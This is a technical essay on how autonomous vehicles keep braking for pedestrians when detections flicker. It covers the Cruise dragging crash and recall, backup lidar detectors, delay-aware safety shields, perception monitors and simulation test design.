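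According to Luu's notes on the full company report, the car could have driven up to 100 feet before its second stop. It stopped early because its wheels were turning at different speeds, one of them against the woman's leg, and the software wrongly classified this as a sensor failure. Cruise defined the resulting degraded state as the presence of "one or more latched failures". The design had a latch for suspected faults in the car's own equipment, but no equivalent latch to keep the car from moving after it hit a person.

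The five-state machine would have gone from BRAKING to HOLDING at 1.78 seconds and stayed there, because the impact was a possible contact with a person. A release rule based only on the road ahead would have wrongly released the brakes, since that road was clear. The unresolved part of the zone was underneath the car, outside the lidar's view. A left-side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never tracked them.

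Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under it, is unambiguous. He would also have required a remote operator's approval. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, so even a short hold would have let them see the scene before the car moved.

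### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, describes the defect as collision software that could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary. The fault could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise said the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident" with the new software.

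The repair therefore addressed the failure to hold the stop. As the notice describes it, the recall did not cover the late braking or the loss of the pedestrian's track before the impact. NHTSA had opened the investigation to examine more broadly whether Cruise cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It identified five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and found that the cars had acted to avoid the collision in all five. By the time it closed the case in January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating and had no automated cars on public roads. The notice mentions no independent test of the company's claim about the new software.

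### When the latched hazard is a ghost

A latch makes false detections more disruptive. In the memoryless controller, a false detection lasting one frame slowed the car by 0.6 metres per second. With a latch that releases only at standstill, a false detection that satisfies the confirmation rule stops the car completely. At the rate of 11 false alarms an hour calculated earlier for the two-in-four rule, the car would make 11 full stops an hour, each risking a rear-end collision.

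The best defence is a release condition that works quickly when the road is empty. If a shadow causes a false detection in the camera image, lidar pulses still reach the road surface where the pedestrian is supposed to be. After half a second of these readings, the state machine releases the brake. By then the car has slowed by 3 metres per second, or 11 km/h, which is unpleasant but leaves a following driver much more room than a full stop. If the supposed pedestrian is far away, the car can also brake more gently while it checks.

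This defence fails when no sensor can see the space, for instance in dense fog. The car then slows to a stop and waits, which is also hazardous in a traffic lane. A designer could shorten the wait by accepting weaker evidence that the space is empty, but that would increase the risk to any pedestrian who is there. The calculation with 19 misses suggests how weak that evidence can be.

Robotaxi operators also have a commercial and political reason to avoid long stops. Koopman notes that stranded robotaxis had drawn intense criticism for blocking streets before the Cruise crash, and suggests that this pressure may have encouraged a design that moved off at once. He still considers a brief wait for remote assistance justified after a collision. A ten-second wait delays traffic less than many parking manoeuvres do, so the objection to blocking streets is stronger for holds that last minutes.

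If the car's view stays blocked, a time limit can trigger a request for help instead of releasing the brakes. After ten seconds without a clear view, for example, the car could switch on its hazard lights and call a remote operator. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs such a call once in 100 hours of driving, and each call takes two minutes, the fleet generates ten calls an hour, or 20 minutes of work, which a small team can handle. This estimate is too low if fog or a network failure stops many cars at once. The designer has to decide in advance what a car does when nobody answers.

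Remote confirmation depends on what the operator can see and the question they are asked. Some of Cruise's remote staff reported seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, yet Koopman points out that the company first classified the crash as minor because its remote assistance team had described it as a "minor collision". An operator who has to state where the pedestrian is now must find her in the images, and might otherwise approve a restart because the road ahead looks clear.

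If contact is unlikely but the evidence remains unclear, the car can creep forward. At 1 metre per second it needs 8 centimetres to brake to a stop, plus 20 centimetres if it waits two frames to confirm a detection and a little more for brake delay. Moving also changes the angle of view, which may make a reflection disappear while a real person stays in place. However, the car must be able to see the ground directly in front of its bumper, and it must never creep when someone may be under it.

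Unexpected resistance at the wheels should end a creeping restart at once. In the Cruise crash, the traction control system reacted to resistance caused by the woman's body 3.8 seconds after the impact, two seconds before the wheel-speed fault triggered the final stop. The software could have begun to stop the car at that point if it had treated the reaction as a sign of an obstacle.

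## What takes over when the main detector cannot be relied on?

A latch holds the brakes through gaps in detection, but only after the detector has found the pedestrian. If detections flicker for minutes at a time, as they may in heavy rain, a car with a latch would stop for one doubtful object after another. To handle such long disruptions, a designer can add a second, simpler detector that can apply the brakes itself, a precomputed rule that blocks risky commands, or a monitor that slows or stops the car when perception becomes unreliable.

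### A detector that checks only geometry

A backup detector can be simple because, as Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, software can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. Avoiding several obstacles one by one is mathematically the same as avoiding the whole area they cover, so the software needs only the distance to each obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. A pedestrian remains the same obstacle even when the label alternates between "vehicle" and "other".

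In a companion paper, *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the same group ran such a detector beside a complete driving system, Apollo 5.0. The detector uses Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm without a neural network. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so in each direction it measures a column of points, starting with the road near the car. The algorithm calculates the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road, the slope stays near zero. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats the upper point, and every point above it in the column, as part of an obstacle.

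Suppose the lidar is 2.2 metres above a flat road, and three neighbouring lasers point at the ground 20, 22 and 24 metres ahead. A pedestrian stands 20.5 metres ahead. The first pulse reaches the road, and the second and third hit her 15 and 32 centimetres above the ground. The line from the road to the first point on her rises 0.15 metres over 0.5 metres, a slope of 17 degrees, which is already enough. The line between the two points on her is vertical, so the slope changes by another 73 degrees.

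The algorithm can be proved to detect any upright obstacle that two pulses land on. If the first slope is A, the slope changes by A at the first point and by 90° − A at the second. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, far above the threshold. If only one pulse lands on the obstacle, the algorithm finds it only when A exceeds 10°. Bansal and colleagues note that nobody has yet managed a comparable analysis for perception based on deep neural networks.

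### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on three conditions. Every pulse that hits something solid within range must return to the sensor. The obstacle must be wide enough for a pulse to hit it; for the lidar in the Waymo recordings, the minimum width at 75 metres is less than 20 centimetres. At least one pulse must also land on the road in front of the obstacle, which excludes anything within 6.7 metres of that lidar. The proof therefore does not cover a person close to the bumper unless the car has additional sensors mounted lower down.

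The proof also covers only the step that separates road from obstacles. Later steps group the points and filter out false detections, and the proof does not rule out a filter removing a real pedestrian.

From the distance at which detection is certain, Bansal and colleagues derive a speed limit. If the detector always finds an obstacle by the time it is D metres away, and the car brakes at a rate a after a delay L, the car can stop in time from any speed up to

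v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For the simulated car, with braking of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. This corresponds to a D of only 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres. The sensor had 32 lasers, and the obstacle, the rear of a car, was 0.75 metres high, so it could fall between the beams at longer distances. A sensor with more lasers would raise the limit.

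The assumed delay is too short for the worst cases the researchers measured, in which detection took 38 milliseconds and the remaining checks took 10. These figures lower the limit to 17.4 metres per second, or to 16.7 if the car also has to wait a tenth of a second for the next lidar reading. The reductions are small, but a worst-case guarantee should account for them.

A more serious restriction is that the guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The system still brakes for a moving pedestrian if the area she could reach before the car can stop overlaps the car's path. But someone who steps out 10 metres ahead may leave too little room to stop, however well the detector works.

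### Results on recorded and simulated drives

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo recordings. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting each obstacle once per frame, of which 7,565 were far enough from the sensor and posed a risk of collision. An automatic check accepted 7,402 detections and flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the human-drawn label was too large or in the wrong place, and in the other ten the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes.

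The researchers found no misses in 7,565 observations, but these came from only 16 scenes and showed the same objects repeatedly. The evidence is therefore much weaker than it would be from 7,565 independent observations, which would put the miss rate below 0.04 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves. They report no false-alarm rate for these recordings, which matters because the detector can trigger braking for a bush or a plastic bag.

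In simulation, the car approached a stopped vehicle that the researchers had deleted from the main detector's output. The car travelled at 5 to 40 metres per second and started 10 to 100 metres away. Below the speed limit, the backup produced the same outcomes as a car that braked from the first instant, so it avoided every collision that braking could avoid. Above the limit, it had more collisions than that car. The deletion simulates a detector that continuously misses the vehicle, so these runs provide little evidence about one that flickers.

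### An override that lets go too soon

The backup brakes only when it finds a dangerous obstacle that is missing from the main detector's list. It repeats this comparison whenever either list changes and does not latch the override, which ends once the main detector reports the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that hitting a deer, for example, might be better than swerving or braking into other traffic, and that the backup cannot judge which is worse.

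The rule works badly with flicker if the main system has its own confirmation rule. Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 10 metres per second with a pedestrian standing 12 metres ahead. The main detector detects her in every other frame, but the main controller needs three detections in a row, so it never brakes. The backup brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared in the frames where the detector misses her and releases the brakes in the others. The average deceleration is 3.75 metres per second squared, so the car hits her at about 11 km/h. If the backup had ignored the main detector, the car would have stopped in less than 7 metres.

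The backup system in *Perception Simplex* probably would not have braked for Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, although the paper lists that crash among those that motivated the design. Uber's software never stopped detecting her, so she would have appeared on both the main system's and the backup's lists of obstacles, and the comparison would have left the main system in charge.

A better test is whether the main system's planned path avoids the obstacle. If the backup finds something solid 20 metres ahead and the plan is to drive through that spot, the car should brake, whatever the main detector has listed. This test would also let the backup cover errors in confirmation and prediction. The backup would intervene more often, though, because many objects in the way now will have moved by the time the car arrives.

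### A shield for late observations

Sometimes a correct detection arrives late. A shield can allow for this delay by checking each command before it reaches the brakes or accelerator and replacing any that could lead to a collision. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, computes such shields by treating driving as a game in which the car and the pedestrian take turns. The method works backwards from collisions to mark every situation from which the pedestrian could force one. The shield then allows only actions that keep the car out of those situations. The method does this computation before the drive, so on the road the software only has to look up which actions are allowed.

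When observations arrive late, the software has an old observation and a record of the car's own commands since then. Several present situations may fit both, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. The method first computes which actions are safe with no delay, then adds one step of delay at a time. For example, an action is safe with a delay of three steps if it is safe with a delay of two after every observation that could come next.

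Cano Córdoba tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with pedestrians near a crossing. In each half-second step, a pedestrian could move 1 metre in any direction. The car in the model could brake at only 2 metres per second squared, a deliberately low figure. A situation counted as unsafe if the car was moving faster than 2 metres per second within 5 metres of a pedestrian who was nearer to the crossing than the car was.

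To slow from 10 to 2 metres per second, this car needs 4 seconds and 24 metres. In 4 seconds the pedestrian can walk 8 metres towards it. Adding the 5-metre margin, the car has to start braking when she is 24 + 8 + 5 = 37 metres away. If the latest observation is 1.5 seconds old, she may already be 3 metres closer than reported, so the car has to brake when it is 40 metres from her reported position. The car travelled 15 metres in those 1.5 seconds, so she was 55 metres away when the sensors took the reading. The table gives these calculated distances, with the computing times from the thesis in the last column.

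| Delay | Car's distance from her reported position when it must brake | Distance in the delayed reading | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 37 m | 37 m | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 38 m | 43 m | 9 s |
| 1.0 s | 39 m | 49 m | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 40 m | 55 m | 119 s |

In the simulator, too, the shield started braking earlier as the delay grew. The car never broke the safety rule, although it occasionally reached states in which the shield had no permitted action left. Cano Córdoba attributes these states to the model's rounding of speeds and distances.

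The same method could bridge gaps in detection. If the detector loses the pedestrian for three steps, the last observation of her is 1.5 seconds old, as it would be with a delay of that length. The thesis doesn't test this. The method also would not protect a pedestrian the detector has never found, because the shield's calculations would not include her.

The guarantee also depends on the pedestrian's top speed. The model assumes at most one metre per step, or 2 metres per second, which is faster than a normal walk but slower than a run. Someone running at 4 metres per second could be 6 metres from their reported position after 1.5 seconds, twice the distance the shield allows for. The shield's behaviour is undefined when a pedestrian moves faster than the model assumes. Raising the assumed speed would cover runners, but it would also make the car brake for people standing on the pavement.

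### Risks that add up

A shield can be less cautious if it uses probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. Cano Córdoba describes a car-park shield that allows an action if the chance of avoiding a collision stays at or above a fraction λ of the best achievable chance. If λ is 0.9 and the best achievable chance is 99 per cent, the shield allows any action that leaves at least an 89.1 per cent chance of avoiding a collision.

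This limits the risk of each decision but not of the whole drive. The thesis gives a counterexample in which a driver keeps choosing an action that the shield allows, and the probability of a collision approaches 1. Even with λ at 0.999, a car that gave up the full permitted share of its chance of avoiding a collision at every tick, ten times a second, would have only 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 55 per cent, of that chance left after one minute. Such a sequence of choices would rarely arise in real traffic, but a designer who wants a limit for the whole drive has to set one separately.

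The car-park design also computes a separate shield for each pedestrian and allows only the actions that every shield permits. If one shield permits only braking and another only accelerating, no action remains. Cano Córdoba never saw this happen in the experiments, where braking hard at low speed was typically safe.

### Switching back and forth

Any backup creates a new way for the brakes to oscillate. In a second CARLA test, two cars approached a crossing, and the shield often switched on and off within a single run, especially with longer delays. It braked because the other car might have accelerated since the last observation. When the next observation showed that the other car hadn't, control returned to the main driver, which sped up until the shield intervened again.

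Choosing the replacement action well reduces the number of interventions. In a simpler test, a robot collected targets on a grid while avoiding a moving figure. With a delay of three steps, a shield that only listed the permitted moves intervened 182 times in 2,000 steps on average. A second shield, which replaced each forbidden move with the permitted move that kept the robot furthest from danger, intervened 122 times, but the robot collected about 11 per cent fewer targets.

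A minimum stay in the backup limits the switching directly. Suppose that a switch can enlarge a disturbance, such as an error in the distance to the car ahead, by a factor of up to μ. Suppose also that the backup, left to work, shrinks the disturbance by a factor of e^(−λt) in t seconds, where λ is now a rate of decay. The car must be free to enter the backup at once, so only the backup can have a minimum stay, T. One full cycle contains two switches and one stay. If the main controller at least doesn't make the disturbance worse, it shrinks over the cycle when

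μ² × e^(−λT) < 1, or T > 2 ln(μ) ÷ λ.

If each switch can double the disturbance and λ is 0.5 per second, the minimum stay is 2.8 seconds. With a shorter stay, the disturbance could grow from one cycle to the next, even though each controller works well by itself.

The effect of a minimum stay in the backup also depends on when the clock starts. Suppose the minimum is 2 seconds, the detector misses the flickering pedestrian in 31 per cent of frames, and every miss sends the car to the backup. If the clock starts on entry, the car returns to the main controller about every 2 seconds, usually for only a frame or two. If each new miss restarts the clock, the car needs 20 frames in a row without a miss to return. The chance that any given 20 frames contain no miss is 0.69²⁰, or 0.06 per cent, so the car almost always stays in the backup until the flickering stops.

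Restarting the clock also prolongs false alarms. If the backup brakes at 2 metres per second squared, a single false trigger with a 2-second stay slows the car by 14 km/h. When the evidence is doubtful, limiting the car's speed is easier to justify than braking for the whole stay. The end of the stay should allow a return to the main controller, but not require it. If an obstacle is still in the path, the release conditions from the previous section still apply.

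### Judging when perception is unreliable

A monitor tries to recognize that perception is failing without knowing which object it has missed. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built one that learns which driving conditions go with missed objects. It is a fuzzy monitor, which means that a situation can belong to a group of conditions to a degree between 0 and 1. The degree is

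1 ÷ (1 + d² ÷ σ²),

where d is the distance between the current conditions and the centre of the group, and σ is the spread of the group. At the centre the degree is 1, and one spread away it is 0.5.

The monitor learned from 6,127 dashcam images and the errors that a widely used camera detector made on them. Each image came with its weather, road type and time of day, and measures of brightness, contrast and blur. The monitor sorted the images into ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One centred on a dark, low-contrast city street on a clear night, the other on a city street on an overcast day. An engineer can read these group descriptions and bar the vehicle from driving itself in those conditions.

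The monitor did poorly as a live alarm. The researchers compared it with other methods on about 2,300 new images from the permitted conditions. They counted a miss as hazardous if the car was in the region directly ahead, which simplifies the stopped-car safety case. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
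| Random guess | 40% | 43% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 3% |

Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors do, but in their results it increases safety the least. It interrupts driving far less than the others because it seldom raises an alarm. They suggest that there was little safety left to gain because they had already excluded the bad conditions. But the detector missed at least one object in about 41 per cent of the remaining images, and the monitor flagged only 4 per cent of those.

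The test contained only about a dozen hazardous misses, so the percentages in the middle column are imprecise. That number also differs between monitors, although all of them were supposedly tested on the same images, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Even a 3 per cent false-alarm rate is high for an alarm that runs continuously. At ten frames a second, with independent false alarms that each start or restart a 2-second stay in the backup, the car would spend almost half its time there. False alarms caused by weather or lighting would cluster, leaving longer periods without any. The lidar monitor described earlier has a far higher false-alarm rate and would keep the car in the backup almost all the time.

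A vehicle can treat unstable detector output as a warning and slow down, as in the safeguard that Ganiuly and colleagues simulated. This approach doesn't need the weather labels that the fuzzy monitor uses. People supplied those labels for the test images, but a car would have to determine the weather itself. Monitoring for instability misses a detector that consistently fails to see a pedestrian, so a vehicle needs both kinds of monitor.

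### Planning before the fault is certain

Much of the work on fail-safe planning assumes that the software has already identified the fault. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and divides its methods into reactive and proactive. A reactive method switches to a fallback once the software has observed a fault or reliably inferred it, so its safety depends on that earlier inference. The review found that designers handle most internal faults, such as sensor failures, reactively.

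This approach is poorly suited to flicker, because the software may have to act for several seconds before it can tell whether the detector is failing. Proactive methods are better suited because they plan for several possibilities at once. The plans share a first segment that keeps a safe response available for each possibility, and the vehicle commits to one plan only later. Zheng and colleagues apply the idea mainly to uncertainty about other road users, such as whether a driver will cut in.

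The same plan could cover a doubtful pedestrian. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian may be standing 40 metres ahead. After braking at 2 metres per second squared for one second, the car is 27 metres from her and needs 10 metres to stop. It can still stop comfortably if she is real or drive on if she isn't, and the detector has had ten more frames. The plan fails if the software leaves her out of the possibilities it considers, so it still needs some evidence, however weak, that she might be there.

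### When fog or glare affects everything

Two detectors protect a pedestrian only if they rarely fail at the same time. Suppose that in clear weather the main detector misses her in 5 per cent of frames and the backup misses her in 0.1 per cent, independently. Both then miss her in 0.005 per cent of frames. Now suppose that 1 per cent of driving is in fog, where each detector misses her in half of the frames, still independently. Both miss her in a quarter of the foggy frames, or 0.25 per cent of all frames. Fog therefore accounts for about 98 per cent of the frames in which both detectors miss her.

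Glare is a smaller problem for this pairing, because low sun that washes out a camera image usually leaves lidar working. But if the main detector relies on the same lidar as the backup, dirt on that sensor can stop both from detecting pedestrians, however different their software is.

Fog undermines the geometric proof because pulses no longer return from everything they hit. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that lidar loses 90 per cent of its range in haze and 99 per cent in dense fog, so a range of 100 metres would shrink to 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog. With a range of 10 metres, their formula gives a speed limit of about 44 km/h on a dry road, or 32 km/h if a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared. With a range of 1 metre, the pulses from the roof wouldn't reach the road, so the method would have nothing to compare.

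The rule probably exaggerates the loss because it treats absorption by the air as the only limit on range. In clear air, the main limit is that the returning light spreads out. A vehicle would do better to measure its range as it drives, for example by checking how far away it still receives echoes from the road surface, and lower its speed to match. Bansal and colleagues leave detecting fog to other systems, so their guarantee holds on a real road only if one of those systems works.

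The shield has a similar weakness. It allows for a report that is up to 1.5 seconds late, but not for one that is wrong or never arrives. If fog hides the pedestrian, or an overloaded computer delays the report by 2 seconds, the actions the shield permits may no longer be safe. The fuzzy monitor takes its brightness, contrast and blur readings from the same camera as the detector it checks. This works for dark or blurred pictures, but the readings don't change when a van hides a pedestrian in a bright, sharp one.

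### Stopping in lane or pulling over

If perception doesn't recover, the vehicle must try to reach a minimal risk condition, the simplest of which is a stop in its own lane. Stopping this way requires little more than a view of the road ahead, so a geometric detector may be enough. The danger is that traffic behind will then hit the stopped car. This risk is modest on a slow city street but severe on a motorway, especially in fog, when following drivers see the car late.

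Pulling over takes the car out of traffic but requires more from the perception system that has just failed. The software has to find the edge of the road, check the next lane for cyclists and recognize a safe place to stop. Pulling over is the wrong choice after a possible collision with a person, as the Cruise crash showed.

A rough comparison is possible. Let q be the risk per second of driving with impaired perception, and s the risk per second of standing in the lane. If pulling over takes t seconds of extra driving, and help arrives after w seconds, pulling over is safer when

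q × t < s × w.

This comparison leaves out any risk at the roadside, and the omission slightly favours pulling over. If the manoeuvre takes 20 seconds and help takes ten minutes to arrive, pulling over is safer as long as driving on is less than 30 times as dangerous per second as standing still in lane. If a remote operator can get the car moving again within a minute, that threshold falls to 3 or less, and stopping in lane is much easier to justify.

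The values of q and s depend on what has failed and where. If the front camera is blinded but the lidar and side sensors work, driving slowly to the next lay-by may add little risk. In dense fog that affects every sensor, q may be very high, but so is the risk of standing in a fast lane. The car may then do best to creep towards the edge of the road with its hazard lights on, slowly enough to stop within the few metres it can still measure. If it can't measure even that far, it has to stop where it is. To avoid that choice, it has to slow down and leave the fast road while its sensors still work.

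## How are these responses tested, and what do the rules require?

One successful stop is weak evidence that a braking controller works, because the result can depend on which frames the detector misses the pedestrian in. In simulation, a tester can repeat the same encounter thousands of times and change only which frames have misses. The test below does this for a car at 50 km/h. It runs in any simulator, such as CARLA, that lets the tester edit the data passing from the sensors to the controller.

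### A test to run in simulation

The car drives along a straight, dry, empty road towards an adult standing in its lane. The detector produces ten frames a second, and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Each run starts five seconds before the car would reach her, which gives the tracker time to settle. If the car stops, she stays there for another five seconds and then walks away. The run continues until the car has moved off, so that the test catches a car that stops and then drives at her. In a second version, she walks across the road at 5 km/h to test whether a gap in detections erases the record of her speed, which can't be tested if she stands still.

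The simplest disturbance is a single gap in detection that starts one tick after the controller first brakes. Timing the gap from the brake command means that early-braking and late-braking controllers lose the pedestrian at the same stage. If a memoryless controller starts braking 20 metres from her and coasts through the gap, the car stops about a metre short after a four-frame gap. It hits her at 8 km/h after a five-frame gap and at 36 km/h after a ten-frame gap. A tester can check the set-up against these figures. With a working latch, the car should stop in the same place however long the gap lasts.

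Real flicker has many gaps, so the next step is to vary the miss rate and the gap length separately. Let p be the share of frames that miss the pedestrian and g the average gap in frames. The two-state Markov chain described earlier produces both if

chance that a miss follows a detection = p ÷ (g × (1 − p)),

chance that a miss follows a miss = 1 − 1 ÷ g.

The table gives the first of these chances for twelve settings.

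| Miss rate | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 5 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a miss rate of 50 per cent and gaps of one frame, detections and misses alternate. Along each row the miss rate stays the same while the gaps grow longer, so any change in the results comes from gap length. Piazzoni and colleagues varied miss rate and gap length in a similar way when they tested Apollo.

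The tester runs each setting with 100 random seeds, which fix the pattern of misses and slightly vary the car's starting position. Every controller gets the same seeds, so differences in results can't come from one having an easier pattern of misses. Testing two controllers on twelve settings and an undisturbed control takes 2,600 runs, or about 14 hours of simulated driving at 20 seconds each. If a setting produces no collision in 100 runs, its true collision rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

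The undisturbed control run uses a perfect list of objects. Without it, a tester could blame flicker for a controller that can't stop for a standing pedestrian at all, as happened with Apollo. The test also needs runs on an empty road with false pedestrian detections of varying frequency and duration. Otherwise, a controller that brakes at the first detection and never releases the brakes would get the best score.

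### Where to introduce the errors

The tester can introduce errors into the raw sensor data, for example by deleting lidar points or darkening camera images, and run the detector on the altered data. The misses then cluster as they usually do for that detector, and scores, labels and box positions change along with them. But the tester can't choose how long each gap in detection lasts, and a simulated image may cause errors that a real image would not.

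Editing the list of objects gives exact control over the gaps but leaves out the detector, so it doesn't show whether any real sensor would produce them. It also leaves out jittering boxes, changing labels and ghosts unless the tester adds them. The test includes the tracker's coasting and confirmation only if the tester deletes the pedestrian before the tracker receives the list. Deleting her later tests only the controller.

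The two methods work best together. A tester can record how long detection gaps last when the sensor data are degraded, or better still on real roads, and then insert gaps of the same lengths into the object list.

In *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles*, Matos (2025) ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator and made sensors either stop sending data or produce severe noise. The faults began at one of five points on a route, including an encounter with a pedestrian at a crossing. Lidar and gyroscope faults led to erratic driving and collisions, while the system tolerated other faults better.

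A gyroscope measures how the car is turning and doesn't detect pedestrians, so a collision after a sensor fault isn't necessarily caused by a missed detection. A test that edits only the object list would not find such a failure. However, silencing a sensor or adding severe noise doesn't separate the effect of the miss rate from the effect of how long each detection gap lasts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to keep braking when detections flicker.

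### Measures that reveal an interrupted stop

| Measure | How to count it | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Share of runs in which the car touches the pedestrian | Stops that barely succeed |
| Impact speed | Speed at the moment of contact | Stops that barely succeed |
| Missed braking episodes | Periods that require braking in which the car never brakes | Braking that starts and stops again |
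| Unnecessary hard braking | Times the car starts to brake hard when the true scene doesn't require it | Holding on too long after a justified start |
| Brake reversals | Times the brake command drops by more than 2 m/s² and rises again while the car still needs to brake | Steady braking that starts late |
| Time to release | Time from the pedestrian leaving the path to the brakes releasing, negative if they release first | Anything that goes wrong before the release |

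The 12-metre example shows why a test needs several of these measures. A memoryless car that detected the pedestrian in alternate frames hit her at 19 km/h. It had no missed braking episode, because it braked about eight times, and no unnecessary hard braking, because she was really there. Only the collision, the impact speed and the reversals reveal the fault. With more room, the car would have stopped in time, and only the reversals would have revealed the fault.

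It is also useful to report the share of the required braking time during which the brakes were on. This share is about 50 per cent in the same example, and would be close to 100 per cent with a latched controller. The tester should calculate it from the brake command, not from the car's speed.

### Two closed-loop studies from 2026

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what its sensors detect next. Pham and colleagues ran one in CARLA on 155 routes that require braking for vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles, with three traffic seeds per route. Another program steered, and the braking controller acted on the camera detector's output. The researchers compared their selective method, which re-examines only parts of the image at higher resolution, with detectors that process the whole image. In the first row of the table, the controller received the true scene from the simulator.

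| Input to the controller | Missed episodes per run | Unnecessary hard braking per run | Preventable collisions in 465 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scene | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole image, low resolution | 0.44 | 4.25 | 7 |
| Whole image, higher resolution | 0.33 | 3.97 | 5 |
| Whole image, full camera resolution | 0.32 | 4.77 | 6 |
| Selective method | 0.28 | 3.07 | 2 |

The first row is the undisturbed control, and it shows that nearly all the failures came from perception. The full camera resolution produced more unnecessary hard braking than either lower resolution. The differences in collisions are small. The selective method had two collisions, which is significantly fewer than the eight with another low-resolution setting, but not significantly fewer than the five in the third row.

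The study provides little evidence about holding the brakes through a gap in detection. The researchers counted an episode as missed only if the car never braked during it, so a car that pulsed its brakes could score as well as one that braked steadily. They also didn't count intermittent hard braking as unnecessary if the scene required hard braking. All the detectors shared a controller that held the brakes at standstill, and the researchers did not vary that hold or report how long it took to release.

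Their definition of a preventable collision is also narrow. It excludes side and rear impacts, and any collision in which the need to brake arose less than v ÷ 6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h that is 2.7 seconds. If a car at that speed never brakes and hits a pedestrian two seconds after the need arose, the collision doesn't count as preventable. Yet braking at 6 metres per second squared after a 0.4-second delay would have stopped the car about 6 metres short of the pedestrian. Pham and colleagues say the experiment "characterizes braking behavior, not driving safety", which is fair.

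The other study comes closer to the test above because it deliberately introduces misses. *CARE* describes a lidar that can send only some of its pulses in each frame and uses camera detections to aim some of them at objects it isn't yet tracking. The researchers ran 245 episodes in CARLA with five seeds and a fixed controller that braked for detected objects. In one scenario, a pedestrian darted out from behind a parked vehicle while the lidar used 10 per cent of its pulses. With camera guidance, the system detected the pedestrian at about 15 metres, and the car braked in all five episodes and stayed at least 5.7 metres away. When the lidar relied on its tracking history, it detected the pedestrian at 11.9 metres, and the car braked in three of five episodes.

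The researchers then made the camera miss up to 40 per cent of its detections and delayed its signal by two frames. The ranking of the methods did not change. The misses affected only the camera signal that aims the lidar. The researchers added none to the lidar detections that trigger braking, so the result does not show that braking can tolerate a high miss rate. Once the lidar has found the pedestrian, the tracker can keep aiming pulses at them without the camera. Even at a 40 per cent miss rate, the chance of three misses in a row is only 6 per cent if the misses are independent, so they usually delay the camera's signal by just a frame or two.

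No episode in the study ended in a collision, so the collision count doesn't show which method is better. Five episodes per method are also too few to compare them. If two failures to brake fell at random among the ten episodes, both would fall on a given method more than one time in five. The study didn't vary gap length or measure reversals or release, and it makes no claim about deployment. It supports using a camera to find a hidden pedestrian sooner, but it doesn't test what the brakes do when the pedestrian disappears again.

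### What the US standard tests

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 sets the US requirements for automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, publishes it as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. In the pedestrian tests, the car must warn the driver and brake so that it "does not collide with the pedestrian test mannequin", so contact at any speed is a failure.

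| Mannequin | Its speed | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, struck near the car's edge if it doesn't brake | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right, struck at the car's centre | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
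| Adult standing in the path | 0 | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

None of these tests makes the detections intermittent, and the test conditions exclude many common causes of flicker. Testers don't run the tests in rain, fog or smoke, or towards a low sun, and the sensors must be "free of debris or obstructions". The main exception is the dark tests, which take place at no more than 0.2 lux, less than the light of a full moon. Detections from such a weak camera image may well flicker. The car could still pass if they did, because the standard measures only whether it touches the mannequin.

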